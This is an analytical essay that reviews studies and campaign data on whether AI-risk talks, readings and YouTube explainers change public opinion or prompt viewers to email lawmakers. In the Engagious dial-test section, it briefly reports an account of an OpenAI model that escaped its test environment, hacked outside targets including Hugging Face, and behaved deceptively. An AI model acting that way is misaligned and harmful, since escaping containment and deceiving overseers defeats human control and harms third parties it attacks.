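In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. The study covers a live event rather than a video, although a recording is on YouTube. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

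About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Unlike the Observatory, Kestin and Soares reported decreases as well as increases. Twenty-nine people gave a higher range afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. Counting only the increases gives a rate of 33%, and subtracting the decreases lowers it to 26%.

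| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern supports the idea that newcomers are the easiest people to influence, but the sample is small, and the figure for experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates. The newcomers had also chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with a very alarming title. Their initial estimates were similar to the rest of the sample's, so they were already far more worried than most people.

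Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left early because they found Soares unconvincing, the remaining 89 would make the event look more persuasive than it was. The anonymous format probably reduced the pressure to agree with him, as Kestin and Soares note, but people still knew the survey was about whether the event had changed their views. Another limitation is that Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

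Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because it was already close to 100%. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

### Readings and written arguments

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson describes a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short explanations of AI risk, spending about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

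These percentages are far higher than the Observatory's, but Wilson's question made it much easier to report an effect. Wilson asked participants once how the reading had affected them, instead of having them rate their concern before and after. Some may have reported an effect to be polite, especially the 20 of the 100 who were Wilson's friends and family. The other 80 came from Prolific.

Wilson assigned the readings at random, so the study could compare them fairly with each other. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average scores, and an explanation of how AI might take its goals too literally had the lowest. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. No participants read something unrelated to AI, so the study could not show whether any of the readings had an effect.

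Wilson nevertheless took the study's effect size as confirmation that short readings can change people's views. But the statistic he used, Cohen's f, measures how much the four groups differed, so it would be zero if all four readings had alarmed everyone equally and could be large if one reading had no effect and another made people less worried. The pilot is better evidence that such a study is cheap to run, since recruiting the 80 strangers cost $125.71.

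A larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found much smaller effects. According to PulseAugur's automatic summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people read arguments that AI is an existential risk and estimated the probability. When the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. Without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by 1.3%. The Observatory's first study found an average increase of 6.8 points, about five times as large if both figures are in percentage points.

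The difference may have several causes. A news item with a famous speaker may be more moving than a written argument, and participants in 2022 had probably thought less about AI. The answer format may also matter, since AI Impacts found that both the estimates and the changes in them depended on whether people used a text box, a slider or buttons. This is a reason not to compare average probabilities from studies that collected them differently.

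The result with counterarguments is particularly relevant to YouTube, where comments often contain objections and the next recommended video may be a critical response. An experiment that measures people's views immediately after one video leaves out these counterarguments.

### Randomized tests of written messages

A randomized experiment randomly assigns people to see either a message or something else, then compares the groups' answers. Random changes, news and repeated questions affect both groups about equally, so the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the message's effect on their answers. But random assignment doesn't remove demand effects.

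*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarizes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. Apart from a control group, participants read one of three articles about how AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

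The frightening article raised people's perception of the risk most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share of readers who rated the risk extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article also increased support for a six-month pause the most. But people found it less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear.

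All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that hope builds support better than fear. People who read the hopeful or frightening article were also somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk. The study did not measure whether they later did so.

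Otto pointed out that the experiment used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the writing could have caused the differences. The same problem would affect an experiment comparing one Rational Animations video with one from Species. Johanna also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Even so, her experiment had a control group, so it is better evidence that a message about AI risk can change what people say they believe than the Observatory's studies are.

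In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used experiments with news headlines to test the concern that messages about extinction will distract the public from problems AI is already causing. The University of Zurich reported that people remained aware of present-day threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This is somewhat reassuring for makers of AI risk videos, but a long video could compete more strongly for people's attention than a headline that takes a few seconds to read.

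### Campaign tests

Campaign groups usually want to know which message will make people act, so they tend to compare topics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the Seismic Foundation tested 18 short messages on six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

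This method ranks the messages against each other, so one must come last even if all of them are persuasive. It can't show whether anyone became more worried about extinction. A one-line message also has no room to explain how a disaster might happen, which is the main purpose of a long video. The ranking is therefore more useful for choosing a title than for judging the video itself.

A randomized trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, gave people more to read and found similar results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI in March 2026. Reading about human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The group registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards. In its funding appeal, *How to mobilize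 people on AI risk*, the group proposed to measure actions such as signing a petition as well as stated intentions, which would improve on studies that only ask about beliefs.

This result, like Seismic's ranking, is compatible with the Observatory's, because someone can list AI as an extinction risk and still feel there is nothing useful to do about it. A high conversion rate is therefore weak evidence that viewers will respond to a call to action.

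Focus groups run by Engagious, a company that tests political messages, suggest that a real incident can make the danger from AI more believable. The company's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen, showing researchers which passages persuade them.

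In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, all heads of AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizable persuasive effect.

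The company also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping an argument that AI is making people dumber and acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Because of these changes and the lack of a control group, the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Participants in the first round supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that is true more generally, a video could increase support for regulation without changing anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

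Before releasing a video, its maker could use a dial test to find passages that lose or annoy people. *UK Compass* used one to test five AI policy messages in Britain. The strongest messages said who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should happen next. But a passage that people like while listening won't necessarily affect what they think a month later.

There is also an ethical objection to choosing messages this way. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) criticized organizations for surveying the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. Ng strongly disagrees with warnings about extinction, but his objection applies to any test that rewards alarm alone. A misleading video might do better on such a test than an accurate one.

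### An experiment on an explainer

A researcher could test the effect of the AI 2027 video by randomly assigning people to watch either it or a control video of similar length and quality about something else. A third group could watch a video about another extinction risk, to measure how much of the effect comes from being reminded of extinction risk in general. Using several AI explainers would make the results depend less on the peculiarities of a single video.

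The researcher should ask the opening questions about a week before the viewing, mixed in with questions on other subjects so that participants are less likely to connect them with the video. The researcher should ask the same questions immediately after the viewing and again a month later. The study could also test two of the criticisms of the AI 2027 video by asking participants why AI might be hard to control and how much experts disagree about it.

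Everyone assigned to a video should stay in the analysis, including people who stop watching. Otherwise, the AI group might contain only those who liked the video enough to finish. Letting participants leave early without losing their payment would make the test more like ordinary viewing.

To estimate the effect on likely viewers, the researcher could show all participants several titles and thumbnails, ask which video they would choose, and then randomly assign them a video to watch. Among participants who chose the AI video, the researcher could compare those who saw it with those who saw something else. This would deal with self-selection far better than a survey of existing subscribers.

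The experiment would need much larger groups than the Observatory's, which had 50 people each. Suppose 34% of the control group name AI as an extinction risk, compared with 44% of the video group immediately after watching and 39% a month later. About 370 people per group would give a good chance of detecting the immediate difference, but detecting the lasting one would take about 1,450. If a quarter of participants ignored the final survey, each group would have to start with nearly 2,000.

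A simple comparison of two groups would cost about $35,000 if 3,900 people were paid $12 an hour for 45 minutes, plus the recruitment platform's fees. This is roughly a quarter of the lower estimate of the AI 2027 video's production cost. A third group would add about $17,000. A funder supporting several channels could split the cost between them and test one video from each, although small differences between the videos would still be hard to detect.

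## What experiments on other persuasive videos found

Until someone runs such an experiment on an AI safety explainer, research on other persuasive videos is the best guide to its likely effect. Political scientists and psychologists have tested hundreds of these videos, usually with a comparison group and far more participants than the Existential Risk Observatory had, and have mostly found small effects.

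Researchers often express these effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would raise agreement from 50% to 55%.

### Video compared with text

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested whether people find a message more convincing on video than in writing. They used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19, and gave each of 7,609 Americans a random selection. For each video, they randomly assigned participants to watch it, read a detailed transcript or see neither. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the video's main claim.

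People who watched a clip were more likely than people who read its transcript to believe that the events in it had really happened, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they agreed with its claim only slightly more than the readers did, by 0.08 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.11 for the COVID-19 clips. Reading the transcript raised agreement by 0.07 and 0.14 compared with seeing nothing, so the total effect of watching was about 0.15 for the advertisements and 0.25 for the COVID-19 clips. On an evenly divided question, that is about 7.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

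The advantage of video may be even smaller in practice, because a good article is probably more persuasive than a transcript. But a cinematic half-hour film would lose more than a short advertisement when reduced to a transcript. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo, as quoted by MIT News, that video might catch people's attention more than text and so reach a wider audience without being more persuasive. That could well be true of the AI 2027 video, since many of its viewers would never have read the written scenario.

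### Campaign advertisements

Campaign advertisements are the most thoroughly tested persuasive videos. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports experiments with 34,000 people, run in 29 weeks during the 2016 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch one or two of that season's campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement.

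The 49 campaign advertisements changed ratings of the candidates by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They changed voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack ads and positive ones. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight errors in the published figures and text but does not change either average.

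*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement changed voting intentions by 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race, by 1.2 points in other races that year and by 2.3 points in races in 2018. Selective publication is unlikely to have inflated these figures, because the researchers had access to every experiment in the testing company's archive. But they measured the effects immediately after people watched the advertisements, and they expected much smaller effects when the advertisements ran on television or online.

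Advertisements were often 50% more or less persuasive than average. Well-known theories about tone, emotion, facts and testimonials were little help in predicting which would succeed, and features that worked in 2018 did not predict success in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues calculated that a campaign might do best to spend more than 10% of its media budget on testing. An AI safety channel can't make ten versions of a $160,000 film, but it could test several openings or scripts, which would probably be more useful than following general advice about whether to frighten people.

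### Videos against misinformation

Psychologists have tested videos that teach people to recognize manipulative arguments before they encounter them, an approach called prebunking. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five such videos, each about 90 seconds long, for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). One was about emotional language and another about false dichotomies, which present two options as the only ones available.

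In six randomized studies with 6,464 people, participants who watched one of these videos were better at spotting its technique in made-up social media posts. The effects ranged from 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such a short video. The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked some viewers one question within 24 hours. They compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar people who had not seen the videos.

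| Video | Effect in the first randomized study | Effect on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The average effect on YouTube was 0.09, equivalent to at most 4.5 percentage points and just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The two columns use slightly different statistics, and part of the drop comes from the test itself. Participants in the randomized studies rated ten posts, which measures ability more precisely than one question and so tends to produce a larger standardized effect. Even so, anyone who had seen only the first set of results would have expected a much larger effect from the YouTube campaign.

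A later test on Instagram found a much larger effect. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation. They then asked users a two-choice question about a manipulative headline. Of those who had watched the advertisement, 60% answered correctly, compared with 38% of the control group. The gap was still 22 percentage points five months later.

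Much of this gap may come from differences between the people in the two groups. Instagram's system did not let the researchers assign users entirely at random, and in the group shown the advertisement, they polled only people who had watched at least half of it. They targeted 45,285 of these viewers to get 403 answers, but had to target 188,137 people in the control group to get as many. The viewers were therefore about four times as likely to answer the poll. They may have been more attentive, or more interested in the subject, before they saw the advertisement.

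This could also explain why the gap didn't shrink, since there is no reason to expect a difference in attentiveness between two groups to fade in five months. Van der Linden and colleagues argued that people's choice of whether to answer biased both groups equally, but that is hard to reconcile with such different response rates.

### Following creators for months

The experiment most like following an AI safety channel took place around the 2024 US election. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to follow five new creators on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram from August to December. The researchers recommended progressive creators who mostly covered politics to some participants, and progressive creators who mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion but occasionally discussed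 policy to others. A placebo group got creators who avoided politics, and a control group got no recommendations.

The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged people to watch. Some participants received only the recommendations, while others could also earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the creators' videos. The main results come from the second group, who reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group, or roughly 55 to 75 more in total. Most of the videos were a minute or two long, so this adds up to perhaps one to two hours of extra viewing.

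Shortly before the election, participants who followed either type of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than the placebo group's. This was partly because the placebo group had become more conservative. Chmel and colleagues suspect that this group's extra time on social media exposed it to more right-leaning videos. An AI safety channel could have a similar problem if its viewers go on to watch videos that dismiss the risk.

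Only a fifth of the videos by creators who seldom discussed politics were political, but these creators changed policy views about as much as the political ones did. Their followers also rated them as more informative and trustworthy. This is encouraging for groups such as ControlAI that sponsor general science channels. But these creators made around ten policy videos each during a year-long fellowship, so the result may not apply to a single sponsored episode.

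Two of the authors help run that fellowship. They helped design and interpret the study but had no access to its data. The team published its hypotheses in advance.

### How long the effects last

The table converts the main results to percentage points on an evenly divided question where the researchers did not report them that way.

| Study | Participants | What they watched | When they answered | Effect |
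|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | 7,609 | Short clips | Right after each clip | 7.5 to 12.5 points on the clip's claim |
| Coppock and colleagues | 34,000 | One or two advertisements | Right after | 0.7 points on voting intention |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Over 500,000 | Campaign advertisements | Right after | 0.8 to 2.3 points on voting intention |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, on YouTube | 22,632 | A 90-second advertisement | Within 24 hours | At most 4.5 points on a quiz question |
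| Van der Linden and colleagues | 806 at first, 676 later | A 19-second advertisement | Within 10 days, then after five months | 21 points, then 22, on a quiz question |
| Chmel and colleagues | 4,716 | Dozens of short videos | Just before the election, then in January | About 5 points on policy views, weaker by January |

Few of these researchers surveyed people again much later, so the table contains little evidence about whether effects fade. In Chmel and colleagues' study, the differences in policy and party views were smaller in January than before the election, although the quiz payments had continued until late December. The end of the campaign may explain some of that decline. The effect in the Instagram study did not fade, but that study's groups were poorly matched.

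Earlier research suggests that the effects of campaign advertisements fade quickly. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that online advertisements shown more than a million times had only a small effect on votes, and wrote that such effects "dissipate rapidly over time". However, Wittenberg and colleagues cite studies in which newspaper articles and opinion pieces had lasting effects on people's views about policy. They point out that voters may have firmer views about candidates than about issues, so the format may not explain the difference.

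The effect of an AI safety video will therefore probably fade, but how quickly is very uncertain. None of these results supports a general rule like the one Otto used, that about half of the effect persists. Prebunking researchers have found that memory is a leading predictor of how long the effects of prebunking last, and that short lessons about one technique have longer-lasting effects than broader lessons. If the same is true of AI risk, viewers may retain more from a video with one clear argument than from one that covers many.

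### Changing behavior

Chmel and colleagues measured whether following the political creators changed people's knowledge, views and behavior. Before the election, followers were 19 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer questions about current events correctly. Their policy views changed much less, and they were several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. But the researchers found no effect on whether people registered, voted, attended protests or took part in politics in other ways.

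Donations are the main exception. In January, followers of both types of progressive creator favored liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than the control and placebo groups did. But choosing a cause during a study takes much less effort than going to a protest. It was also hard for videos to increase voting in the 2024 election because turnout was already very high.

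The prebunking studies found a similar but smaller drop. The videos improved people's ability to recognize manipulation more than they improved people's stated intentions about what to share. On Instagram, 0.31% of the people polled after watching the advertisement clicked a link to learn more, compared with 0.11% of the control group. Clicking is real behavior, but the same differences between the groups could explain much of the gap.

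Fear may be an especially unreliable way to get people to act. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a review of experiments, describes one in which a story about influenza had more effect than plain information on how threatening people thought the disease was. But the story had no more effect on their intentions, their behavior or whether they felt able to protect themselves. The reviewers suggest this was because the video emphasized how influenza spreads rather than how well vaccines work. A film about AI taking over could easily have the same weakness if viewers don't learn of anything useful they could do.

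### Documentaries

People who want to fund AI films often point to famous documentaries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by researchers at the Seismic Foundation, cites studies of *An Inconvenient Truth* (about climate change), *Blackfish* (captive killer whales) and *Cowspiracy* (animal farming) as evidence that films can bring an issue to public attention and mobilize people. It gives no figures for how many viewers changed their behavior or for how long.

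These films are also a poor sample for predicting the next film's effect. Researchers study *An Inconvenient Truth* because it was a hit, and seldom study documentaries that few people noticed. A successful film may come out when interest in its subject is already growing, which makes it hard to separate the film's effect from other causes.

The same researchers include *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, but think a film about AI might not match it because an AI takeover has no precedent. Viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The argument is reasonable, although incidents involving AI agents have since given filmmakers some real events to use.

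Animal advocates have more experience with documentaries than the AI safety field does, and that experience has made at least some of them cautious. In a comment on Messinger's retrospective, Stien, of Animal Charity Evaluators, wrote that many animal welfare documentaries already exist and that some advocates and funders want more because of personal experience or intuition. Her organization has reviewed the research, but she wrote that there was no clear evidence that documentaries are a cost-effective way to help animals.

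The lack of clear evidence doesn't mean the films failed. Stien noted that some of the studies date from a time when people watched media very differently, and that the lessons might not apply to AI. But animal advocates made many films and still could not show that the money was well spent, so the value of AI safety videos may not become obvious just because there are more of them.

### Paid viewers and willing viewers

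Chmel and colleagues measured how much difference it made to pay people to watch. Recommending creators without offering quiz payments increased viewing by only about 30% as much as the payments did, and correct answers about the videos by about 15% as much. Paid participants watched 9.5 times as many of these videos in weeks when a quiz was open as in other weeks, so some were watching for the money.

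The YouTube prebunking campaign allows a rough estimate of how much skipping reduces a video's average effect. *Prebunking on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lewandowsky, 2022) reported that YouTube showed the videos to five million people, of whom one million watched them. If watching increased correct answers by 4.5 points and skipping had no effect, the average increase among everyone shown a video was 0.9 points. A funder who pays to advertise an AI safety video should expect a similar reduction.

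For people who find a video themselves, the effect could be larger or smaller than in an experiment. Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be too low, because people feel more connected to creators they choose than to ones they are paid to follow. The creators in their experiment were most persuasive among participants who trusted them and felt connected to them. But the effects seemed larger among people who had initially disagreed with the creators. Someone who chooses a video about AI risk is more likely than average to agree with it already.

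### Applying the results to AI risk

Opinions about AI risk should be easier to change than voting intentions, because many viewers have thought little about the subject and it divides people by party less than a presidential election does. In Hewitt and colleagues' data, advertisements had the smallest effects in the presidential race, where voters already knew the candidates well. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the COVID-19 clips, many of which were not political, persuaded people more than the political advertisements did.

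This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hewitt and colleagues found that the effects of advertisements differed more between the 2018 and 2020 races for lower offices than between the presidential race and other races in 2020. Coppock and colleagues expected that advertisements might work better in the primaries, when voters knew less. Instead, the estimated effect on candidates' ratings was larger in the general election, though the difference could be due to chance.

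An opinion that changes easily can also change back. People keep hearing reasons to hold their party's position on an issue, but someone who learned about AI risk from one video may hear nothing more about it for months. As political groups spend more on AI and the parties take clearer positions, opinions about it will probably become harder to change and more stable.

The tested videos also differ in length. Most last between a few seconds and a few minutes, and none of these experiments tested a single 33-minute film. A long film has time to explain an argument, but its effect depends on how much of it people watch.

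These experiments suggest that a good AI risk video might change answers to an evenly divided question by 5 to 12 percentage points immediately, and by 1 to 5 points several months later. The later range is partly guesswork, because so few researchers have measured lasting effects. The Existential Risk Observatory measured a larger change, a 15-point rise in support for a pause, but did not use a control group.

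Even a small lasting effect can change many minds if the audience is large. If three million American adults watched the AI 2027 video, a lasting change of 5 percentage points would mean that about 150,000 people had changed their minds, and a change of 1 point would mean 30,000. But small effects are very hard to detect. With 34% of the control group naming AI as an extinction risk, researchers would need nearly 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a lasting effect of 2 points, about six times as many as for 5 points.

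## Actions traced to a video

Some AI safety videos ask viewers to email a lawmaker, and others point them to a course, a career adviser or a protest. These actions are easier to measure than small changes in opinion. Organizations can record how many people take them, but have more difficulty telling how many did so because of a video.

### Links, traffic and sign-up questions

The most direct way to trace an action to a video is to use a web link that appears only with that video. When someone follows the link and sends an email or fills in a form, the organization records the video as the source. This misses anyone who watches on a television and later looks up the organization on a phone. It also misses people who take the same action elsewhere. For example, a ControlAI video could prompt viewers to email American lawmakers through *Take Action on AI*, a tool run by the nonprofit Center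 for AI Safety, and ControlAI would have no record of those emails. The method can also count actions by people who haven't watched the video, if a viewer pastes the link into a group chat.

Without a special link, an organization can compare its traffic before and after a video's release. If a sign-up page usually gets 100 visitors a day and gets 600 on release day, the organization might credit the video with the extra 500. This method counts viewers who search for the organization by name, but it also counts extra visitors who came for other reasons. When 80,000 Hours announced the AI 2027 video in its newsletter, for example, some readers may have clicked through to its website without watching. The method also misses viewers who act months later, because they can't be distinguished from ordinary traffic.

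An organization can also ask people how they heard of it, but their answers may be vague. BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety and biosecurity, and many of its applicants simply said "LinkedIn", which could mean an advertisement, a friend's post or a private message. BlueDot asked 125 of these applicants to be more specific (Adam Jones, *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, 2024). Of the 51 who replied, 26 had seen a post, 15 had seen an advertisement or a post from BlueDot's own course accounts, and four couldn't remember.

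Jones concluded that BlueDot could credit "at least 32%" of these applications to its advertising. That figure represents 15 of the 47 people who remembered. The true share could be lower, because the 74 people who never replied might have answered differently. The answer "YouTube" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a Robert Miles video, a sponsored mention on a science channel or an advertisement before a music video.

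### Two videos made with ControlAI

The best-known traced result comes from *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which Siliconversations released on 30 May 2025. The video shows that emailing one's representatives with ControlAI's tool takes 17 seconds. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi compared the result with that of ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations.

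| | Siliconversations | Rational Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Views when Trazzi compared them | at most 80,000 | 1.4 million |
| Emails to representatives | over 2,000 | "many fewer", with no figure given |
| Emails per view (calculated) | at least 2.5% | less than about 0.14% |
| Place of the request | the whole video | the end of a general explainer |

The second action rate, 0.14%, is an upper limit that assumes 2,000 emails from 1.4 million views. The Siliconversations rate was therefore at least 17 times higher. Trazzi's account of the larger video is second-hand, and neither ControlAI nor Rational Animations seems to have published how many emails the video led to.

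The number of emails may also exceed the number of people who sent them, because an American has two senators and one representative and could write to all three. If every sender did so, about 670 people sent the 2,000 emails, equal to 0.8% of the number of views. That would still be a good result for a request to contact a politician, but it is a third of the headline rate. Anyone comparing action rates needs to know whether the organization counted messages or senders.

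### Why the smaller video led to more emails

Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations was "relentless" about the request and made it the entire point of the video, instead of discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link for interested viewers. But the two videos also had different audiences, and a small channel's viewers may be unusually loyal.

A video's action rate can fall sharply as it becomes more popular, even though it is prompting more people to act. Suppose 20,000 of the 80,000 views came from regular viewers, who sent one email for every ten views, and the rest came from strangers who sent none. The action rate would be 2.5%. If YouTube then showed the video to another 1.3 million strangers, and one in 2,000 sent an email, the number of emails would rise from 2,000 to 2,650, but the rate would fall to about 0.2%.

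Audience size can't so easily explain why Rational Animations got fewer emails in total, because reaching more strangers doesn't reduce the number of emails that regular viewers send. The channel had about 350,000 subscribers in April 2025, many more regular viewers than a little-known channel would have. Loyalty could explain the result only if those subscribers were much less willing to act than Siliconversations' viewers. That is possible, since most Rational Animations videos aren't about AI and many people may subscribe for the animation.

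Novelty is a weaker explanation. Comments under Rational Animations' announcement, *RA x ControlAI video*, suggest that its video was out by May 2025, so it probably came before Siliconversations' video. Its viewers would then have had less time to tire of requests to email politicians. But ControlAI may have made its tool easier to use between the two releases, which would have helped Siliconversations.

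The requests may also have differed. One reader described the Rational Animations video as ending with a call to support or join ControlAI. Viewers who subscribed to its newsletter in response acted on that call but would not appear in a count of emails. The Siliconversations title also advertised a quick way to do something about AI, so it probably attracted people who were already willing to act, while those who clicked on *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* had only shown an interest in the question.

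Even so, Trazzi's explanation is the most plausible, because it accounts for the low total as well as the low rate. ControlAI could test this explanation the next time it commissions a group of videos. It could randomly choose half of the creators to build a whole video around the request, ask the others to put the request at the end of an explainer, and give each video its own link. With a dozen or so videos, the test could detect only a large difference, but the gap Trazzi described was very large.

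Some readers of the announcement objected to any request tied to a single organization. One argued that viewers who trusted Rational Animations might later feel betrayed by something ControlAI did, and that general advice about AI risk would hold up better over time. Someone who replied in defense of the video agreed with the second point. But actions prompted by general advice are much harder to trace, because viewers would scatter across many organizations and each organization would get only a few of them.

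### ControlAI's 160,000 messages

Andrea Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, reported that between December 2024 and January 2026 more than 30,000 people used the group's tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. Over the same period, ControlAI published 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. The message count covers all of ControlAI's public campaigning, and Miotti did not say how many of the messages came from the videos.

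The 2,000 emails from the Siliconversations video are about 1% of the total. If all 14 videos had done equally well, they would account for 28,000 messages, or about one in six. To produce half of the messages, the videos would have had to average about 5,700 each. A video with 1.8 million views, like the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, would need an action rate of 0.3% to reach that. This is more than twice the highest rate the Rational Animations video could have had, so most of the messages probably didn't come directly from viewers who had just watched a video.

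ControlAI's mailing list is the obvious alternative source of the messages. It had more than 200,000 subscribers by May 2026, according to an assessment by lgonza (2026) and a co-author. Miotti's totals average about five messages per sender, which suggests many people wrote more than once or to several lawmakers at a time.

The effects of the videos and the newsletter are hard to separate, because a video may have led someone to subscribe. Suppose a viewer sends one email after watching a video, subscribes, and sends four more over the next year in response to newsletters. If ControlAI credits each message to the link that prompted it, the video gets one and the newsletter gets four. If it credits every message to the person's first contact, the video gets all five. ControlAI could publish both counts, and the difference would show how much of a video's value comes from finding people who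 will act again.

Volunteers' tools make the total even harder to establish. Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that campaigns on AI risk, built a website called MicroCommit that gives users requests for action to review. The network's *Our impact* lists more than 1,500 users and 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". If 1,500 people had sent all of those messages, they would have averaged more than 90 each, so the figure probably includes most of the messages that ControlAI also reports. Adding the two totals would give 300,000 messages, but many would probably be counted twice.

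### From emails to parliamentary supporters

Emails matter to ControlAI mainly because they may persuade lawmakers to support its campaign. In Britain, it asks lawmakers to sign a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and recognizes the risk of extinction. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed. lgonza and a co-author report that British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, and estimate that the emails alone led to about 5 to 10 of the signatures.

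That is one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, the 2,000 emails from the Siliconversations video would have gained one or two supporters if all had gone to British politicians. But many probably went to Congress, for which there is no similar estimate. If the 10,000 emails are nearly all of the British total, that total is only about one in sixteen of the messages ControlAI has counted, and the effect of the rest is unknown.

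Briefings by ControlAI's staff were far more productive. About three people worked on them full time, held more than 160 meetings, and won over roughly 48.5% of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign. If each meeting was with one such politician, 160 would produce about 78 of the 125 supporters. The emails are credited with at most 10 of the remaining 47. Some politicians signed without a meeting or before one began, and some meetings may have included several people.

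The estimate of 5 to 10 may understate the emails' influence. A politician who hears from several constituents might agree to a briefing and then sign, and ControlAI would naturally credit the briefing. ControlAI could check this by comparing how often politicians accepted a meeting before and after constituents wrote to them, although politicians in areas with many concerned constituents may differ in other ways.

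The two people who made this assessment are not independent of ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded and which collaborates with the organization. They relied partly on information from ControlAI's staff, let the organization comment on a draft, and concluded that it should get more money. They disclosed all of this at the start and invited criticism. Their low estimate for emails does not appear intended to promote the email tool, but it strengthens their case for funding briefings.

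### Courses, careers, protests and books

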